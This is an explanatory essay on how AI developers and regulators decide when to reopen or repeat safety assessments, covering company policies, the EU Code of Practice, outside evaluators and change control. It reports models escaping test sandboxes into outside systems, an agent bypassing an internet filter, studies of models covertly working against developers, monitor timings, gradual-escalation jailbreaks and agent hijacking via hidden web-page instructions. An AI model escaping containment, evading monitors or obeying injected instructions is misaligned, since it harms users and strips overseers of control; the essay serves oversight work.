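At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to sign off, as they did with Opus 4.5. The Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critique for them, and OpenAI's framework does not require anything similar. Such objections can suggest further tests, but the two signatories decide what to do about them.

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy relies heavily on regular Risk Reports. A test proposed too late for one report can go into the next, without anyone first having to declare the last decision wrong. In some circumstances the policy also requires outside experts to review a Risk Report. They see it with few or no redactions and publish their view of the company's reasoning, which goes well beyond the yearly check on whether staff followed the procedure. Reviewers have no veto, but they can write that the evidence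 is too thin, and Anthropic then has to run more tests or let the public criticism stand.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches what Google calls a critical capability level, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The body can send back a weak safety case, effectively demanding more evidence. The framework's September 2025 revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Because Google assigns the decision to a body rather than naming two officers, as Anthropic does, outsiders have a harder time knowing whom to hold responsible. Outside testers take part at Google's invitation.

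At all three companies, the people who can demand another test work for the company or sit on its board. The companies differ mainly in how many people must agree before a model is released and how much of the disagreement becomes public.

### What the European Commission can require

The European Commission can order tests that a developer does not want. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, enforceable by the Commission since August 2026, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents don't make clear whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its advisory panel of independent scientists.

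The developer must then provide access through its API or other technical means, including source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the next article of the Act, the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission's power to test doesn't depend on whether the developer has signed off or whether anyone could have foreseen the risk. Even if a developer adopted the strictest rule against late tests, the Commission could still run one. In practice, it will use the power rarely. It has to consult a board of member states and give its reasons for requesting access, and Juniper's cleaning-product recipe falls far short of a risk to the whole EU. The engineer could also finish her three hundred conversations before the Commission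 had drafted its request.

The Commission may also receive a developer's full case for release late. Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer that files an interim Model Report can deliver the full one up to 15 business days after release. If Juniper's maker released it on a Monday, the AI Office might not receive the complete justification until three weeks later. Juniper would already be on the market, and any test the Office's staff requested to fill a gap would come after sign-off. The extra time is a reasonable concession to companies that finish their paperwork at the last minute, but it means that regulators need to accept late tests.

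### Testing by agreement

Government testing institutes have less power than the Commission but often get access to a model sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Their staff can bring expertise that a company lacks, especially when the relevant knowledge is classified. The institutes can also ask a developer for more time or a different version of the model. The developer can refuse and release on schedule, although it would then have to explain that decision if the institute's concern proved right.

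Private evaluators depend even more on the developer. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. OpenAI's advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. In both cases, OpenAI decides whether to involve outsiders.

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. The first agreements, with four organisations, followed on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers copies of models from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on the needs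 of each evaluation. OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms that OpenAI and the assessors had announced. They vary a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on the work |
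|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

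Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and can devise new searches and experiments as it learns more. It can follow up on an odd result immediately, without asking OpenAI to approve another test. But if the result suggests a problem in a different training run, METR needs a new agreement. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary understanding about a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but they still have to agree on its scope.

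Apollo's publishing terms are better than they might have been, partly because they let it tell readers about gaps in what it reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens what it can show. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may also say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

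The assessors have much less access than an employee would. They cannot read Slack, the messaging system that OpenAI's staff use, and they can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots." An outsider can rerun every test in a plan and never learn that an employee proposed another one and a manager cut it. The fastest way to find a test missing from an assessment is to ask the people who wrote it, preferably in private.

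OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. That is a fair defence of a pilot. Access to unreleased models for four outside teams is much more than OpenAI was obliged to offer, but it is still not what Altman promised. Thezvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, so if leadership overrules the Safety Advisory Group on a request for more tests, no assessor is responsible for finding out.

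## What reopens a completed assessment

Suppose Juniper is already on the market, with a properly signed assessment, when the support worker forwards the two transcripts. The head of safety has to decide whether the transcripts are a good enough reason to reopen her own decision. Some rules would require her to reconsider after particular events, such as an incident or a change to the model, and others after a fixed time.

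The fullest written rule uses both. It appears in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary guide, which is divided into numbered Measures. The Measures discussed here come from its Safety and Security Chapter, which covers only models that pose a systemic risk. Suppose Juniper is one of them.

### From a quick check to a full reassessment

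Under Measure 1.2, a developer keeps assessing a model throughout its life. It chooses trigger points for lighter tests, which are usually automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. It can define these points by time, stage of development, who has access, the computing power used to train or run the model, or the model's affordances, meaning the tools and systems it can reach. The developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety policy, so the AI Office can ask why a test runs quarterly and not monthly.

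The developer also monitors the model after release and collects information about serious incidents. Depending on the findings, it broadens or deepens the assessment or runs the full process again. In the full process, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts over. It can keep any part of the old assessment that is still sound.

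Suppose Juniper's maker runs a hundred long conversations on the first of every month. Juniper gives way in one of them in March and in six in April. The rise could be chance, so the engineer runs her three hundred. If those confirm it, the company goes through the full process for misuse but leaves its findings on cyberattacks alone. This is a sensible use of testers' time, provided that the monthly test covers the conditions in which Juniper fails. A test that used only short conversations would have found no failures in any month.

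### What "materially undermined" means

Under Measure 7.2, the developer's Model Report must include a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The test for reopening is in Measure 7.6, which requires developers to update the Model Report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been "materially undermined". Under Measure 1.2, they must then also run the full process.

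To reopen a completed assessment, the developer needs a good reason to think its argument for release no longer works. It doesn't need a failed test or proof that the model is dangerous. Whether new evidence is enough depends largely on what the developer argued. Suppose two transcripts show Juniper giving instructions for making toxic gas. They are reasonable grounds for reopening the assessment if the developer argued that Juniper reliably refuses such requests. But if it argued that Juniper knows too little chemistry to be of use, and the instructions are nonsense, that argument still holds.

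Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5 shows how a developer can make its justification for release hold up better against later tests. The company had already applied the protections for a model that crosses its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so a later test showing that Opus 5 crosses it would only slightly weaken the argument for release, while a test showing that users can get around the protections would seriously weaken it.

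"Materially" is vague, and the developer is the first to interpret it. The drafters could have set a numerical threshold, but one that suits failed refusals, such as a doubling of the failure rate, would be useless for a stolen model. The deadline for the update is also vague. A developer should finish it within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access. The rule is much stricter for a developer that deliberately changes its model, which must finish both the reassessment and the update before customers get the new version.

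### The five example grounds

The Code gives five examples of grounds for an update, and developers may have to act on others.

One is that a condition on the developer's own list has come true. Suppose Juniper's Model Report calls the risk acceptable as long as people can use Juniper only through the company's servers, where a filter checks every answer. If thieves copy the model and post it online, nobody has to debate whether the change is material. The list makes the people who sign say beforehand what would change their minds, though a company that dislikes reopening decisions can keep it short. (The conditions on it are foreseeable by definition, so the Code requires a second look in cases where the unforeseeable-only limit would forbid new tests.)

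Another ground is a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. A definite plan for such a change is enough, such as a plan by Juniper's maker to give it a web browser in June. Change control then determines which of the sixty evaluations to repeat.

A new use can also reopen an assessment, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds Juniper into its advice line, and callers ask how much of a medicine to give a child, which hardly anyone asked before. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives questions about drug doses as an example of requests that people make with harmless intentions but that carry a high risk of accidental harm. An assessment that concentrated on poisoners would provide little evidence about how Juniper responds to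 these callers.

Serious incidents and near misses are also grounds for reopening an assessment, even when they involve a similar model. If a rival's chatbot, built in much the same way, guided a user through making the gas, Juniper's maker would have a reason to reopen its assessment even though Juniper had not done the same. This is one of the best features of the rule, because a developer that waits for its own accident learns the same lesson only after its own system has caused harm.

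A developer may also have to update its report if evaluation methods have materially improved, or if something has undermined the external validity of its tests, meaning how well their results hold in real use.

### Anthropic's paper on single-prompt tests

Anthropic's paper, published on November 13, 2026, raises the question of external validity for many existing assessments. Anthropic writes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and it considers tests with one prompt and one answer unsound for several kinds of harm. People usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

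Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user seeks help with a romance scam by presenting it, a little at a time, as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. The questions look suspicious only when read together. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user, so that each message responds to the last answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

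Counting a conversation as a failure if it contains any bad answer raises the failure rate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose an AI system called Juniper gives a bad answer 1% of the time. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in a conversation with twenty replies would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Its maker therefore can't conclude that Juniper has become more dangerous by comparing a new score for whole conversations with an old score for single answers.

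There is also direct evidence that the kind of test affects the results. Petersen, in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, describes a system from EPFL, a Swiss university, that splits a harmful task into a series of harmless-looking requests. With some models, it got about twice as many harmful tasks completed as single-request tests did.

The paper's stronger argument for reopening Juniper's assessment concerns external validity. All sixty of Juniper's evaluations used short conversations, and its maker can no longer credibly claim that they represent what a determined user would do. A developer that had already tested long conversations could leave its assessment unchanged. The argument that the paper offers an improved method is much weaker, since testers already knew about gradual escalation. The EPFL researchers expected their attacks to work better than single requests,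 and only the size of the difference surprised them.

### The six-month update and its exceptions

Event-based rules work only if somebody notices the event. The Code therefore also has a time-based rule for each developer's most capable models on the market. The developer must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, and the same full process has to support it. There are three exceptions:

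1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
2. The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an already assessed reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

If something goes wrong at a random moment and nobody notices, reviewers who test for it every six months will catch it three months later on average. Monthly reviews would shorten that to about two weeks but take six times as much staff time. The exceptions to the schedule largely address the usual complaint about fixed intervals, which is that safety staff end up writing the same report again when they could be looking for new problems.

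The exception for unchanged models may be too broad. A developer can leave a model alone for a year while outsiders learn to get much more out of it with better prompts and tools. Whether its capabilities have "changed" depends on whether "capabilities" means what the model could always have done or what people now know how to make it do. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, but a developer in a hurry will prefer the first. The grounds about testing methods still apply, though again only if someone notices.

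A company that releases a stronger model every five months might never have to provide a scheduled update on its older models, even if millions of people still use them. It would still have to reassess them after an incident.

The Code has a similar rule for the developer's safety policy as a whole. The developer must review the policy every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the policy's adequacy, or the developer's adherence to the policy, has been materially undermined.

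### Intervals and triggers at the three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code, so these rules apply in addition to their own policies.

Anthropic reopens assessments mostly on a schedule. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover even models that haven't changed, which is more than the Code requires. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. A model could therefore get a different verdict in August even if the model and its test results were the same.

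OpenAI relies more on events. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework covers new and updated releases, as well as significant changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes make the old reports no longer reasonably applicable. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before deploying it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, so that rating reopens the question of whether the company may keep training the model.

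Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, set numerical triggers for testing. The company aimed to test its models every time effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new model before first releasing it, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Anthropic has also moved away from numerical triggers like those in its 2024 policy, which called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

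The old numerical thresholds were crude, because a new tool can make a model much more dangerous without any extra training. But they allowed someone inside the company to say that a test was overdue. It is much harder for an engineer to argue that an improvement is "material" and requires a test when her manager disagrees.

### Grading the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much such policies commit companies to do. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They graded twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passages they relied on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

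Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Best existing commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
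| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column is more informative than the ranking. Companies can't easily dismiss a commitment as impractical if a competitor has already made it.

The percentages reflect what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also involve considerable judgement, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026. They are still a useful guide to what outsiders can hold a company to. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. If a company hasn't said how much risk is too much, it can always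 conclude that new evidence doesn't change its decision.

The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its policy or weakening it without a record of the changes and the reasons for them. Developers who follow the EU Code have to keep such a record for both their policies and their Model Reports.

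### Why waiting for a jump in capability is risky

Reassessing a model only after noticing a jump in its abilities is circular, because a company has to test the model to notice the jump. Stelling and colleagues give two reasons to distrust such a trigger: abilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, and the danger can grow while abilities stay constant, because attackers find new methods or build better software around the model. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its analysis.

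Gradual improvement also makes it hard to decide when to reopen an assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi discusses a trial in which teams of experts used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but asked what number would have shown that it had, and doubted that the method would catch a real step change in advance.

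If each new model is 15% better than the last, none of them looks like a jump, but after five releases the model is about twice as good (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). A developer can avoid most of this problem by comparing each model with the last one that was fully assessed, and reassessing when the total difference gets large enough.

Even a large measured change may not settle whether an assessment should be reopened. Thezvi objected to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the company's threshold for speeding up AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate was for a different internal model of roughly similar ability, so Anthropic has some room to disagree. But outside evidence like this should still make a company reconsider its rating, or at least explain in detail why it hasn't.

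### What OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The incident clearly undermined OpenAI's case for running such models in its research environments.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. It noted that Astra had played no part in the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing of Astra and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It acted on that possibility more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

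Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes what the company had stopped by mid-August and what it was doing before it restarted each activity:

| Paused activity | What came before restarting |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet | OpenAI built a more limited and secure way to execute code, then assessed individual workloads |
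| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | OpenAI hardened and red-teamed its research environments and expanded monitoring |
| The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
| Astra training and evaluations in environments below the new security standard | OpenAI moves each workload to an upgraded environment |

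OpenAI reassessed how well its sandboxes contained a model, whether its monitors would notice an escape, how its models behaved, and what Astra could do. Restarting the work piece by piece was a good choice. A single decision to resume everything would have restarted the riskiest workload at the same time as the safest, and delayed harmless work longer than necessary.

The new monitoring includes its own small reopening rule. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its systems raise a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is much better than letting work continue until somebody proves there is a problem. But at worst, a model may have about an hour before anyone stops it, which is a long time for software that can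 attack a network without help. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

A pause can also block the evaluations needed to justify ending it. OpenAI had paused evaluations along with other work, but it needed them to show that its models were safe to run, so it prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. Any company planning for a pause should decide beforehand which tests can continue and where.

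The conditions are weaker as a public standard. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it started its largest run, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence would have been enough. The run was still on hold on August 18, and OpenAI restarted it on August 28. Ten days may have been ample time, since the smaller experiments were already under way.

OpenAI soon had to stop again. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The failure was much milder than the one in July, and OpenAI caught it, but it was a failure of the containment that the company had spent the summer strengthening. In its November account, OpenAI says the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet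 access. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its isolated systems, so it no longer waits for an incident before retesting those systems.

### Anthropic's review and pause

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on July 21 prompted Anthropic to reopen its own past cybersecurity evaluations and search the transcripts for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, reports three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The evidence was already in the existing transcripts, so Anthropic didn't need to run new tests to find it.

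Third parties had supplied the test environments in all three incidents. Anthropic then halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The November paper describes the arrangements that followed. According to Ryan, Anthropic hardened its evaluation environments, temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, and introduced real-time monitoring for web-search tests that need a connection.

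Both companies therefore made better isolation and closer monitoring part of resuming work, but they restricted different work. OpenAI mainly restricted training and research, and cleared workloads individually. Anthropic concentrated on cyber evaluations, where its incidents had happened. This interrupted less of the company's work, but halting those evaluations reduces what it can learn about its next model's ability to attack computers. If Anthropic had needed to sign off a new model during those weeks, it would have had to wait, use older evidence, or assume the worst and apply stronger safeguards.

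Anthropic has since begun holding back its new models by six weeks, until January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the decision is not connected to any incident. In January the company will review the delay and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress, which leaves Anthropic to decide how much progress is enough.

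## Which tests to repeat when the system changes

Juniper's maker plans to give it a web browser in June. The company can use change control to find the evaluations that the browser may make out of date, instead of treating it as a minor feature and repeating none, or repeating all sixty, which would take weeks and mostly confirm what the company already knows. Change control has to start long before June, because nobody can tell what has changed without a record of what the testers tested.

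### From one version to the next

Juniper consists of a model and a good deal of software around it. The company can change any part without changing the others, so the procedure begins with an inventory of the parts.

1. Fix the version assessed. The record identifies the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation), the tools, the safeguards such as filters and monitors, and settings such as how long the model may reason. Someone who reads the record a year later should be able to rebuild the same system.
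2. Log the change. Before it reaches users, an engineer writes down what will change and why, and who approved it.
3. Classify it. A new colour for the "send" button needs no safety tests, a new filter needs some, and a new model needs a full assessment. The person who chooses the category should not be the one who wants to ship the change.
4. Trace which earlier conclusions depended on the part that will change.
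5. Rerun the tests behind those conclusions, and write new ones for anything the system can now do for the first time.
6. Record the new version, with its results and its sign-off. The next change starts from there.

Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already have to do part of this. Their Model Reports must describe the versions of a model on the market, explain how the versions differ in risks and safeguards, and include the system prompt.

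Tracing works only if the original assessment recorded the assumptions behind each conclusion. The conclusion that Juniper cannot help an amateur make a weapon might depend on its poor chemistry, the filter, or its lack of internet access. The last is the easiest to leave out of the record because nobody had to run a test to establish it. Boeing made this kind of mistake with the 737 MAX when it gave a piece of flight-control software more power without fully redoing the earlier safety analysis.

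When testers rerun an evaluation on a new version, they should also rerun it on the old one. Suppose the original Juniper failed 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 16. That is 60% more failures, but two batches of independent prompts sent to the same system would differ by six or more failures about a quarter of the time. If both versions get identical prompts, testers can focus on the prompts where the results differ, which makes a real change much easier to see.

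### Giving Juniper a web browser

Suppose the company leaves the weights alone. It adds a tool that lets Juniper search the web and read pages, plus a paragraph in the system prompt that explains how to use it. The original sixty evaluations supported seven conclusions:

| Earlier conclusion | Evaluations | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Working from memory, Juniper knows little specialist chemistry | 10 | Stands: same weights, and the tests used no tools |
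| The filter catches dangerous instructions in final answers | 6 | Stands if the same filter still reads every answer |
| Juniper responds well to people in distress | 8 | Rerun a sample, because the system prompt is different |
| Juniper treats users alike whatever their nationality | 7 | Rerun a sample, for the same reason |
| Juniper gives an amateur no real help with a weapon | 8 | Rerun all of them with the browser on |
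| Juniper refuses harmful requests | 16 | Rerun all of them with the browser on |
| Juniper keeps users' private details to itself | 5 | Rerun all of them, because it can now send text to outside sites |

Juniper's chemistry score is still accurate, but the company can no longer use it to argue that Juniper is harmless, because Juniper can now look for recipes it doesn't know. The risk now depends on whether it can find, check and combine pages better than an amateur with a search engine, and a test of its memory provides no evidence about that.

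Rerunning old tests will not find the risks that the browser creates. A web page can contain hidden text instructing Juniper to ignore its user and send the conversation to a stranger, an attack called agent hijacking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found exploitable weaknesses of this kind in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse and act for its user. Juniper's testers therefore need to test it on hostile pages. They also need to learn whether it puts private details into search queries, whether the filter reads those queries, and how it handles a page's request to fill in a form.

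Suppose this takes twelve new evaluations. The company also reruns 29 of the old ones in full and a sample of five from another fifteen, for a total of 46. Repeating everything would have meant 72. The twelve new evaluations don't count as added tests, because they belong to the plan for a version that nobody has signed off yet.

Most of this saving disappears if the company also trains Juniper to use the browser well. New weights could affect any of the sixty results, including the chemistry score, so it would be sensible to rerun every automated test and think carefully about which of the slower ones to skip.

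Small changes can also add up. Suppose each minor update has a 2% chance of invalidating a particular conclusion without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one update has done so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, after ten updates and about 45% after thirty. A company that updates its product every week should therefore rerun the whole set of tests from time to time, even if every update looked harmless.

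### How large a change has to be

Somebody has to decide where minor updates end. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives examples of "covered deployments", the releases that must go through its procedure. They include every frontier model that it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. Significant new features can also count, and Juniper's browser probably would. Incremental updates and distilled models count only if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly significant amount. (A distilled model is a smaller one that a developer trains to imitate a larger one.)

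If a model did not cross a High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions it has distilled, fine-tuned or quantized (stored with less precise weights so that the model needs less computing power), unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. This is a fair presumption about capability, since a compressed copy will rarely be more capable than the original, but a poor one about behaviour. A model fine-tuned to be more obliging to customers may also refuse less often, although it has learned nothing dangerous.

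The presumption also covers fewer models as models improve. OpenAI already applies stronger cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a cheaper copy of that model would not be exempt for cyber risks.

OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing because it can reuse existing safeguards. But a filter that catches one model's dangerous answers may miss another's, particularly if the new model words them differently. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient.

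### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code lets a developer justify lighter treatment of a model by comparing it with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must either have gone through the full process, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

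The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

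If the model qualifies for a particular risk, the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the six-month updates also stop. This test is much better than one based on scores alone. A smaller, cheaper Juniper with the same safeguards and lower scores would probably qualify, but Juniper with a browser could have the same benchmark scores and still not qualify, because hostile web pages are a new route to harm.

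Comparing a new model with a reference model has two weaknesses. A reference model that was on the market before July 2025 may never have been assessed as thoroughly as the Code now requires. And a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one once it has completed the full process, so small gains can accumulate here too.

A company can also narrow a rule when it restates it. The Code allows a developer to skip a six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI considers the update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, and does not mention propensities or affordances. A browser is an affordance, so Juniper's maker would have to provide the update under the Code's wording but could argue that OpenAI's wording does not require it. This may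 be loose drafting, since OpenAI's document is a public summary of a fuller framework and the company has signed the Code itself, but the AI Office should still ask about it.

OpenAI also names the release of an updated model as a possible trigger for lighter tests. It says only that it "may from time to time" run them, so an engineer cannot cite the document to show that a test is due.

### "Substantially modified" models in California

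California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report.

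This approach could work well, because a developer understands its own product better than legislators do, and outsiders can hold it to a test it has published. But the developer has to write the test, and OpenAI gives none for what counts as a substantially modified model in the Frontier Governance Framework it uses to comply with the Californian law. Its examples of changes that call for a new report concern models subject to the EU's AI Act, so a Californian reader cannot tell from them whether a browser would count.

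### Changes that the first assessment planned for

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

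Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system goes on the market that was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

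"Not foreseen" describes changes to the system, so it doesn't support the unforeseeable-only limit on late tests, which is about risks. Suppose a recruitment company builds Juniper into a tool that ranks applicants, and its first assessment includes a plan to let the tool read applicants' websites. A year later, the company switches this on, and applicants start hiding instructions to the tool in their pages. The change was planned, so it does not trigger a new conformity assessment, even if nobody foresaw the trick. The company would still have to deal with the problem under its duties to manage risks and monitor the product. If the company had never planned for website access and the change affected compliance, it would need a new assessment, even if the trick had been obvious beforehand.

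Article 3(23) also depends on what the provider did foresee and write down, which an assessor can determine by reading the file. The unforeseeable-only limit depends on what somebody could have foreseen, which is much harder to establish.

The definition has applied since February 2025, but the duties that depend on it have not started. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they were postponed by the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so its provider has a reason to call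 its improvements small.

### How the FDA approves updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more developed version of the same idea. A manufacturer often needs the agency's permission before it significantly changes a medical device. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than a program that improves with each retraining. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

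Suppose a company sells a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. It expects to retrain the program on images from new brands of scanner. Its plan has three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. The company lists the specific changes it intends to make, here the additional scanners. The program must keep its original intended use, so the company could not use the plan to start detecting tumours.
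2. A modification protocol. The company explains how it will collect data and retrain the program, which tests the new version must pass and with what scores, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. An impact assessment. The company compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how several changes might act together.

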